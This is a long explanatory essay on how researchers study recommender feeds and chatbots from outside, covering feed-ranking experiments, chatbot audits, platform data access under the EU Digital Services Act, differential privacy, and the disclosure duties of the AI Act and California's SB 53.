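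X offered only two feeds, so this experiment could test ranking only as a whole. With a browser extension, researchers can design their own ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built an extension that intercepts a user's X feed before it appears and sends it to the researchers' server. A language model there scores each political post on eight factors, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flags posts that express at least four. The server then returns the feed in a new order. The process adds about three seconds when the user first opens the feed.

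For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved the flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds. The extension deleted nothing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that this was a precaution because of worries about censorship. About three quarters of the 1,256 participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

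People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate changes of this size with about three years of change in American attitudes, but the true effects could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. It is also a little odd that the two effects are so similar, since one group saw 91% fewer of the posts and the other only 23% more. Anger and sadness changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no such difference in the survey afterwards.

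This is compatible with the finding that X's own ranking left feelings about the other party unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how the most hostile posts were ranked, whereas X's ranking both promotes entertainment and demotes news. Their experiment shows that a different ranking could make people slightly less hostile. It doesn't measure how much hostility X's ranking causes, and it can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and the people writing the posts adapted.

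### Questioning a chatbot

Researchers can test a chatbot by asking it many prepared questions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, reports on such a test shortly before a national election. The authority asked four chatbots for voting advice and compared their answers with those of two established online voting aids. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the test used 1,500 fictitious voter profiles, and the chatbots almost never suggested some of the other parties. The voting aids provide a necessary baseline, because 56% would be unremarkable if most of the profiles really suited those two parties.

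Chance is the easiest problem to deal with. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain party in 30% of its answers over the long run. Someone who asks 20 times could easily get anything from 10% to 50%. Asking 1,000 times narrows the range to about 27% to 33%.

Companies also change their models without telling anyone. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions, such as why an issue mattered before 2024, had answers that shouldn't depend on the news, so if those answers suddenly changed, the company had probably changed something. The researchers found several abrupt shifts, some of which matched no announced update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) therefore describes even a model with a fixed name as a moving target.

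Personalisation is harder to study from outside, because companies give researchers little control over what a chatbot remembers. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) connected six models to open-source software whose memory researchers can edit directly, instead of testing consumer products. The models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, always with the same search results. When the memory said that the user liked a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations politically to the right and increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. Only the memory differed, so it must have caused these changes. But ChatGPT and its competitors have their own memory systems, which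 may store or use such facts differently.

The same objection applies to most chatbot research, which relies on the programming interface (API) that companies sell to developers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through their websites. They turned off memory, used a fresh browser for each run, and submitted each question to both versions within seconds of each other, in case an update changed the answers. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and the API's answers were more consistent.

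Even that was enough to change which model came out ahead. On one test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% on the website. The largest gap between the API and the website, 28 points, was on a test of whether a model takes the side of whoever is telling the story. Adding versions of the hidden system prompts that had circulated online barely reduced the differences in accuracy. The companies may also run slightly different models in the two places, which Wang and colleagues couldn't check.

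Researchers who want to know what users experience should test the product itself, but that is slow. To avoid overloading the websites, Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, one pass through Cen and colleagues' questions would take ten and a half days. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests the sensible compromise of running the large test on a programmable copy and a small one by hand on the real chatbot to see whether the results agree.

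### Blocked tools and lawsuits

Extensions generally work only in desktop browsers, and many people use social media only on their phones. On one of the two survey platforms that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people began the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because the others had the wrong device or browser.

Terms of service are a more serious obstacle, because they usually forbid fake accounts and automated collection. X's 2024 terms set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day in breach of its rules. Breaking such terms isn't necessarily a crime. In 2020 a US federal court ruled that researchers who planned to use fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination would not violate the main federal anti-hacking law. But a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the accounts.

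In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. The company said it was protecting privacy, as an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required. An official at the commission replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. In July 2021, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch had ended a study of Instagram with 1,500 volunteers after what it took to be a threat from Facebook. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group reported on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism.

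Legal threats and costs can discourage research even if a company never wins in court. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) report that some platforms hinted at legal action in meetings with them. They also point out that platforms have much larger legal teams than universities, and that legal costs and political pressure have already closed entire research labs.

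### A safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, that researchers who follow certain rules won't face lawsuits or other penalties. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add one to its terms for journalists and researchers who study the platform in the public interest and protect users' privacy, but Facebook didn't adopt it. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have put a safe harbour into US law. Senators proposed it in 2021 and reintroduced it in 2023, but it didn't pass. The 2021 version covered automated collection, data donation and research accounts, so it would have protected most of the methods described here.

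In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed something similar for generative AI. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. The promise about accounts matters because testing whether a chatbot will help with something dangerous usually means breaking the company's rules, and the company can stop the research within seconds by suspending the account, without going to court. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could decide which researchers qualify, so that companies wouldn't choose who scrutinizes them.

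Deciding who should qualify for the protection is hard because companies that collect posts to train AI models could claim to be doing research. Pierri and colleagues note that platforms have restricted access to their data partly to keep such companies out. Proposals therefore limit the protection to work in the public interest and require safeguards for personal data.

A platform can't easily exempt researchers' automated test accounts from its spam defences unless it knows which accounts they are, but then it could also show them a better feed than other users get. To avoid identifying the accounts in advance, an independent body could hold the list and ask the platform to restore any blocked accounts only after the test is over. That would be too late to save an experiment that the platform had already interrupted.

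## What can researchers learn when companies must open their data?

Researchers working without a company's help can see only what appears on screen. The company also has records of what every user saw, how long they looked at it and which version of the ranking they had. EU law now lets researchers request such data. They will learn more if they also get access to experiments, because records alone rarely show whether a feed changed its users.

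### Why records rarely settle questions of cause

Suppose a platform gives researchers complete viewing records for 20,000 teenagers who have also answered a survey. Of those who saw many dieting videos, 30% are unhappy with their bodies, compared with 20% of the rest. The videos may have made them unhappy, or they may have been unhappy already and lingered on the first few dieting videos, so the ranking model showed them more. With records for 20 million teenagers, researchers could measure the gap more precisely but still couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

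Researchers usually try to correct for this by comparing users of similar age, interests and past behaviour. In 2019 Gordon and colleagues tested how well that works, using Facebook's data on 15 advertising campaigns. Facebook had withheld each campaign from a random group of users, so the researchers knew the true effect of the ads. They then ignored the random group and compared people who had seen the ads with similar people who hadn't. In about half of the campaigns, the estimates were wrong by a factor of three or more, even though few outside researchers will ever have better records than Facebook's.

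Companies avoid the problem by randomly assigning versions of the recommender to users, much as Gauthier and colleagues assigned feeds on X, but they usually measure things such as time spent. In 2021 the Global Partnership on AI, an expert body backed by a group of governments, proposed a "fact-finding" study that would use the same method to look for harm. Alistair Knott and Dino Pedreschi, who later proposed mandatory AI detectors, led the work. Outside researchers would agree on a question with a company's staff and choose what to measure. The first question would be whether recommenders lead users towards terrorist and violent extremist material. If users with one version moved further towards such material than users with another, the recommender would be the likely cause. The company would only need to report totals for each group.

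The study doesn't require pushing people towards extremism, which nobody should do. It can compare the current ranking with one meant to recommend less extremist material, or add a new measurement to a test the company already planned to run. A harder problem is that the proposal relied on companies to volunteer, and a company that finds harm in its own product gives lawyers and legislators evidence to use against it.

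### The 2020 election experiments

Meta had already let outsiders take part in experiments of this kind during the 2020 US election. Seventeen academics designed them with Meta's researchers and registered their plans in advance. Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time.

The first papers appeared in 2023. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues ran another experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third and again found no effect on polarisation.

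Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that the first experiment had used an unusual baseline, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election. They estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter in that period. The comparison was fair, since both groups of users were studied during the same weeks, but it tested chronological feeds against Facebook's emergency ranking rather than its usual one.

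Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy news makes up 5% of the chronological feed, 4% of the usual ranked feed and 3% of the emergency one. An experiment run during the emergency would find that ranking removes 2 percentage points of untrustworthy news, when it normally removes only 1. The finding about polarisation has the same limit, since a calmer feed than usual may also polarise people less. *Science* published the criticism but didn't correct the paper. Anyone who repeats such an experiment should insist on a dated log of every ranking change made while it runs.

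Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research sound but didn't recommend the project as a model. Meta decided what was possible, so the academics had what Wagner called "independence by permission".

### Three routes in EU law

The DSA replaces some of that permission with rights. They apply only to the largest platforms and search engines.

| | Advertisements: Article 39 | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
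|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides | Nobody, because the database is open | The platform | A national regulator |
| Typical contents | Ads, advertisers, targeting and reach | Posts, comments and counts of likes | What users saw, internal documents and test results |

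Under Article 39, a company must keep a searchable database of the ads it has shown, and each ad stays there until a year after its last appearance. An entry gives the ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, whom the advertiser targeted and how many people it reached, but the company doesn't have to disclose the price.

An Article 39 ad database doesn't have to show how the platform's own software chose among the people an advertiser targeted, and that choice can greatly affect who sees an ad. In 2019, Ali and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook with identical targeting. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% women, and the audience for lumber industry jobs was 90% men. The researchers could measure this because they had bought the ads. Someone who looked up the same ads in an Article 39 database might find nothing unusual.

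### Public data and the fine against X

Since 2023, platforms have had to give researchers access to public data, which anyone can view but researchers need in bulk. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) report in *Open Sesame* that TikTok's acceptance rate for applications rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rose from 33% to 61%. Applicants who reported their experience waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X, 32 from TikTok and 13 from YouTube, though the YouTube figure is based on only three applications.

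LinkedIn has been vaguer about what it offers researchers. In December 2025, Democracy Reporting International (2025), a research and advocacy group in Berlin, complained that LinkedIn's application form didn't specify which data service researchers would get. The group could find only one public LinkedIn data service that existed to meet a legal duty, and it gave users their own data, not other people's posts.

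X did worst, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million over researchers' access to data, its misleading blue checkmark and its inadequate ad database. It was the first fine under the DSA. Republicans in the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted version of the Commission's reasoning in January 2026 and called it evidence of censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026) read it differently in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Both work for groups that campaign for or study data access, but they support their reading with details from the decision.

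Obstructing researchers accounted for €40 million of the fine. For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for judging applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%, and three part-time employees handled the requests. X turned away people who worked outside the EU or had no institutional affiliation, and steered rejected applicants towards its paid service. Its offer to researchers matched a commercial package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

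X also argued that research had to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. That would exclude someone who collected posts about elections around the world to see how foreign campaigns might target European ones. The Commission replied that research only has to contribute to understanding risks in the EU, and that this can require data from elsewhere. It also decided that a contract can't forbid qualified researchers from collecting public data automatically. They don't have to ask X first, although X may block them until they show that they qualify. This could be the most valuable part of the decision for researchers who risk damages under X's terms.

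The fine may be overturned. X has challenged it in court, and in September 2026 the United States announced it would support the challenge, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. But researchers don't depend entirely on the Commission. Democracy Reporting International sued X in Berlin, and the court confirmed that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X’s Data*. They can enforce it in the country where they are based.

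### A vetted application, step by step

Public posts can't show what users actually saw, so researchers may learn more through Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains that it covers material such as personal recommendation histories and internal documents. The European Digital Media Observatory rehearsed the procedure with Meta, TikTok, regulators and two groups of researchers in a pilot that began in October 2023 (EDMO, 2024). The real procedure has proved demanding. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were on one of the first teams to try it, and their paper *If at first you don't succeed* frankly describes how they failed.

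Three researchers from two Dutch universities wanted to study paid political content on TikTok, starting with Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research service didn't reliably return, and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines.

Applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough, and then meet seven conditions listed in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must show that the data and the time period are necessary and proportionate, and that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.

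Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied for access to TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's portal opened. They applied through the Dutch regulator, which could give only a non-binding opinion. The decision was up to the Irish regulator because TikTok, like most of the largest platforms, has its EU base in Ireland. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

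They had failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. They also hadn't said enough about their independence, their security, why they needed the data and what they would publish. They hadn't failed the other two conditions, funding and relevance to systemic risk, so the regulator seems to have objected to how they documented the project, not to its subject.

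If the regulator had approved, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" for the data. A company can't simply refuse such a request, but it can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create serious security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. According to a law firm's outline on Mondaq, the process also includes possible mediation, an access agreement and continuing checks, and the researcher could lose access at any time. A company that thinks the researcher has no right to any data can also go to an Irish court.

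The condition that the data be necessary and proportionate may be the hardest for good researchers to meet. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) point out in *Seeing in the dark* that researchers who have never seen a platform's data can't know exactly which parts they need. To request posts with certain keywords, for example, researchers must already know which words matter. Botero Arcila and colleagues want regulators to allow requests for data on how a whole platform behaves over a period. Companies are supposed to help by publishing catalogues of the data they hold, but few do so usefully. Klinger and colleagues found that the catalogue from XNXX, a pornography site, was a better example than Meta's.

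Funding is also a problem, because the regulator wants proof of funding before it considers a request for data, and funders want proof of access before they pay.

Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, but they now think of it as a legal filing that a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officers should prepare together. They also defend the strict requirements, because the data can be extremely sensitive. That seems fair for recommendation histories, but it's harder to see why a request for moderation guidelines should need the same safeguards.

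### Has anyone got in?

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 data access applications from researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms about topics such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access.

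Reports from September disagree about whether regulators had granted any researchers vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on 4 September, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using it to study Google's AI Overviews. Twelve days later, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had not yet approved any applications, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

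Weller is almost certainly right. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism* describes only a request, which the group sent to the German regulator in the week the rules took effect. AlgorithmWatch announced the request on its press page on 30 October 2025, and a copy of that page from May 2026 lists nothing about access. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook a pending request for a successful one. The latest figures are therefore 49 applications as of May and no approvals as of mid-September.

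Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a copy of a Wired story from July 2026, gives more encouraging figures. Of the 46 applications that a German project was tracking, 20 were approved and 14 rejected. These seem to be requests for public data, because the platforms themselves made the decisions. TikTok approved 11 of 13, while X rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report to the project voluntarily, and its coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher.

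The data AlgorithmWatch requested would again leave the cause unclear. The group asked how many people visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI Overview. If fewer people click when there is an overview, the overview could be the reason, or Google could be showing overviews mostly for simple questions that need no click. Google could test which explanation is right by hiding overviews from a random group of users. Researchers told the Commission that they wanted the results of such tests, and the detailed rules for Article 40(4) mention these results as data that researchers might request. The article doesn't clearly let anyone order a new test, so the Global Partnership's proposal would still add to the law.

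### Protecting the people in the data

A list of every video someone has watched can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, even without their name. Researchers can work with such data in a secure room, by remote query, or through published totals with noise added.

A secure room is usually a locked-down computer system where researchers can analyse data but can't copy it out. Someone checks the tables and charts they want to take away. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, lists secure rooms among the methods that EU rules allow. DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report* describes researchers' "kafka-esque" experiences in rooms run by platforms, and their worry that such rooms will become the default. A company that runs the room can choose the software, limit the computing power and perhaps see what researchers are looking for.

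An independent host would avoid that. Britain has no working equivalent of Article 40, but a government-funded taskforce recommended such a host in September 2026, along with firmer legal protection for scraping and data donation. Boutopoulou (2026), lead author of the taskforce's report, says in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that a 2025 law already gives the government the powers it needs. But the host's funding, governance and technical design are undecided.

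A remote query lets researchers analyze a company's data without seeing it. They write their code using fake data in the same format and send it to the company, whose staff check it, run it on the real records and return only the results. The Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and companies against extremist content online, used software from the non-profit OpenMined to let outside researchers study recommenders at LinkedIn and Dailymotion this way. The method protects users well, but researchers can't browse the records for surprises, and mistakes in the data are hard to notice.

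Even a total can give someone away. If a company reports that 10 people in a town watched a certain video, and then 9 after one resident deletes their account, everyone knows what that resident watched. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total. Formally, a method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S,

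P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one person can't make any result more than 1.65 times as likely.

The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. Its scale is the most that one person can change the total, divided by ε. One person can change a count of people by 1, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8. An error of that size is a negligible 0.07% of the count if 4,000 people watched the video, but 28% if only 10 did. With 10 viewers, there is also about an 8% chance that the published number is off by 5 or more.

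The protection also weakens with every question, because someone who asks for the same count many times can average out the noise. Suppose researchers want 100 counts about the same people and the company limits the total ε to 0.5. In the simplest scheme, each count gets an ε of 0.005 and noise with a standard deviation of about 283. That standard deviation is about 7% of a count of 4,000, but it makes a count of 10 meaningless. If the researchers count views instead of people, and one person might account for 50 views, the noise has to be 50 times as large.

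In 2020 Facebook used differential privacy for a huge set of statistics about shared links. The noise added to protect users' privacy worked as planned, but the underlying data was wrong. In 2021 the company admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't determine. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Errors like this are why researchers need to check the data platforms supply, and Klinger and colleagues recommend using scraped and donated data to do so.

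### What about chatbots?

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that from January 2027, researchers will be able to use both parts of Article 40 to request data on ChatGPT. The part that covers public data will be of little use, because conversations with a chatbot are private. Removing names doesn't make them safe to share, because someone who discusses an unusual job, a small town and a diagnosis in one conversation may still be easy to identify.

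Researchers have therefore worked with volunteers. For WildChat, released in 2024, Zhao and colleagues gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million. The collection is valuable, but people who know that strangers will read their messages probably don't ask the same things as everyone else.

The companies have the full range of conversations, and some can study them without having staff read them. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described one such system, Clio. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The software groups summaries with similar meanings, and the model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Staff see a map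 of topics, from debugging code to interpreting dreams. In a test on about 19,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also found a network of accounts using Claude to write spam, which staff could not have detected from any single conversation.

Clio's privacy protection depends on language models following instructions and on a minimum group size, so it has no mathematical guarantee. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, a similar system that satisfies differential privacy. OpenAI took a simpler approach that year, in which Chatterji and colleagues used software to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations into fixed categories. They found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. To compare use across occupations, they worked in a secure data environment that released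 only totals covering at least 100 people.

In all of these studies, the company chose the questions. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, which would have been more than a million people. Nobody outside the company could check that estimate, and small errors matter when such conversations are so rare. If the true share were 0.15%, software that caught every case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users would report about 0.25%, two thirds too high.

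A reasonable equivalent of vetted access would let approved researchers define a sign of harm themselves, test the definition on conversations that people had agreed to share, and have the company run it on a random sample of the rest. The researchers would get back noisy totals and an error rate. This would work well enough for a harm that has affected a million people but badly for one that has affected only ten, because the noise and the minimum group sizes would hide it. To study such rare harms, researchers would still need people to volunteer their own logs.

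Totals also can't show how a chatbot affects its users. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had about 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end and had less contact with other people. But participants decided how long to talk, so, as with the dieting videos, the cause is unclear: the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have talked to it more. OpenAI could learn more by reminding a random group of users to take breaks, checking that they then talk less than a group without reminders, and asking both groups a few weeks later how lonely they feel.

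## What must companies write down, and who checks it?

Few outsiders will work with a company's own records, so lawmakers have also made companies write reports about their systems. The people who write these reports know the systems better than anyone else, but their employer benefits from a favourable account. How much a reader can learn from a report depends on what the law requires it to include and on who checks it.

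### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card, a page or two to accompany a trained model. The card states what the model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. One of their example cards covered a model that detects smiles in photos and gave separate error rates by age and gender. This breakdown matters because a model tested mostly on young faces can score well overall and still fail on many older ones.

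Chatbot developers now usually publish a longer document, the system card, which covers both the model and its safeguards. A typical card includes results on standard tests, attempts to get the model to help with hacking or biological weapons, tests for deception, and the company's reasons for releasing the model. Some cards are well over 100 pages long.

For years companies could publish model cards whenever they liked. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. Until the cards came out, people had to decide whether to rely on these models without them.

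### What the AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including details of the model's design, training, computing and energy use. They must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. They must also give a shorter version to businesses that build products on the model. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

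The public gets a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the main public datasets and say whether they used scraped web pages, licensed material, users' data or text generated by other models. The answers can be very broad. One size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used 5,000 times as much text as the other.

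Large developers also have to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. A company that scraped 20 million domains, for example, would list 2 million. A publisher whose site isn't listed couldn't tell whether the company had used it, and even a listed publisher wouldn't learn which articles the company took. California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026, and it also requires only a high-level description.

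The AI Act places more duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers who follow it write a safety framework that states how much risk they will accept and what they will do as a model approaches that limit. They also write a report on each model, with their tests and their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. They send both documents to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

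Under the code, developers are also supposed to bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but both still have to comply with the Act.

### What California requires

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes more of this public. It requires developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model, with basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish and follow a safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for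 false statements about catastrophic risk.

The law covers a narrow set of harms. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Gradual harms, such as a chatbot making a million people lonelier over time, would not qualify. Companies may also black out trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

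| Document | Who can read it | Who outside the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | The AI Office, if it asks |
| AI Act: training-data summary | Everyone | The AI Office, if it asks |
| Code of practice: safety framework and model report | The AI Office, with some public summaries | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
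| SB 53: framework and transparency report | Everyone, with redactions | Nobody has to |
| DSA: risk assessment | Everyone, with redactions, after the audit | A yearly auditor and the Commission |

### How much developers disclose

The best measure of how complete developers' public documents are is an annual scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third and newest edition, came out in December 2025 and scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item a company discloses. Under one indicator from the first edition, a company earns a point for disclosing the wages it pays the people who label its data, whether those wages are good or bad. The researchers don't check payrolls, so a high score is evidence of openness but not of good conduct or even accuracy.

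The average score was 40. IBM scored highest with 95, xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each, and the biggest US developers scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release and with what effects.

| Edition | Developers | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
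| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' own search | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the developers | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 developers; the researchers compiled the other 6 | 40 |

foxxelabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) describes the last change as a collapse, which goes too far. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same indicators as the first edition, but developers could now earn points by disclosing something new in their reports, and they did. For 2025 the researchers raised the bar for several indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. They also dropped some developers with high scores and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22. The nine companies in both editions went from an average of 55 to 49. That is a fall of 6 points, not 18, and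 tougher indicators could account for some or all of it. The individual changes are more striking than the average: Meta went from 60 to 31, and IBM from 64 to 95.

Companies also seem to score higher on transparency when they write their own reports. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the seven companies that did so averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25. Some of that gap probably exists because secretive companies don't volunteer to write one.

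The models in this edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, came out before SB 53 took effect, so the scores can't show whether the new laws have helped. The laws may help less than their length suggests, because much of what the AI Act requires goes only to regulators. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews 13 organisations, warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A school choosing between two chatbots can't use information that only regulators receive, though regulators can use it to investigate companies.

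### Platforms' accounts of their own risks

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how their recommenders, moderation, advertising and use of data contribute to the risks, which they must then reduce.

Many companies assess risk with a scoring grid. A platform might rate the chance that children see pornography as 4 out of 5 and the severity as 5 out of 5, which gives a risk of 20. If it then decides that its age checks lower the chance to 2, the risk falls to 10. But multiplying the ratings adds no evidence. Finding out whether the age checks work requires a measurement, such as the share of test accounts with a child's date of birth that still got through.

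Scott and Jahangir put the reports into a searchable library and read the 2026 batch, which was still incomplete on 1 December. Most companies now compare their child protection with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them, and Snapchat added new risks, including the recruitment of children into crime. Generative AI, which most companies treated as an emerging threat in 2025, now appears throughout the reports. Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, wrote that AI has made fake reviews harder to spot.

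X's report shows that a company can name a risk without addressing its own role in it. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. In the report, X acknowledged that AI features make such images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images made elsewhere and then posted on X. Readers can notice this gap because the investigation is public, but they are much less likely to notice when a report omits a risk that only the company knows about.

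In May 2026 the Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In its preliminary findings a year earlier, the Commission had objected that Temu relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. Test purchases arranged by the Commission also suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe goods, such as baby toys and small electronics. The fine came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation.

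### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

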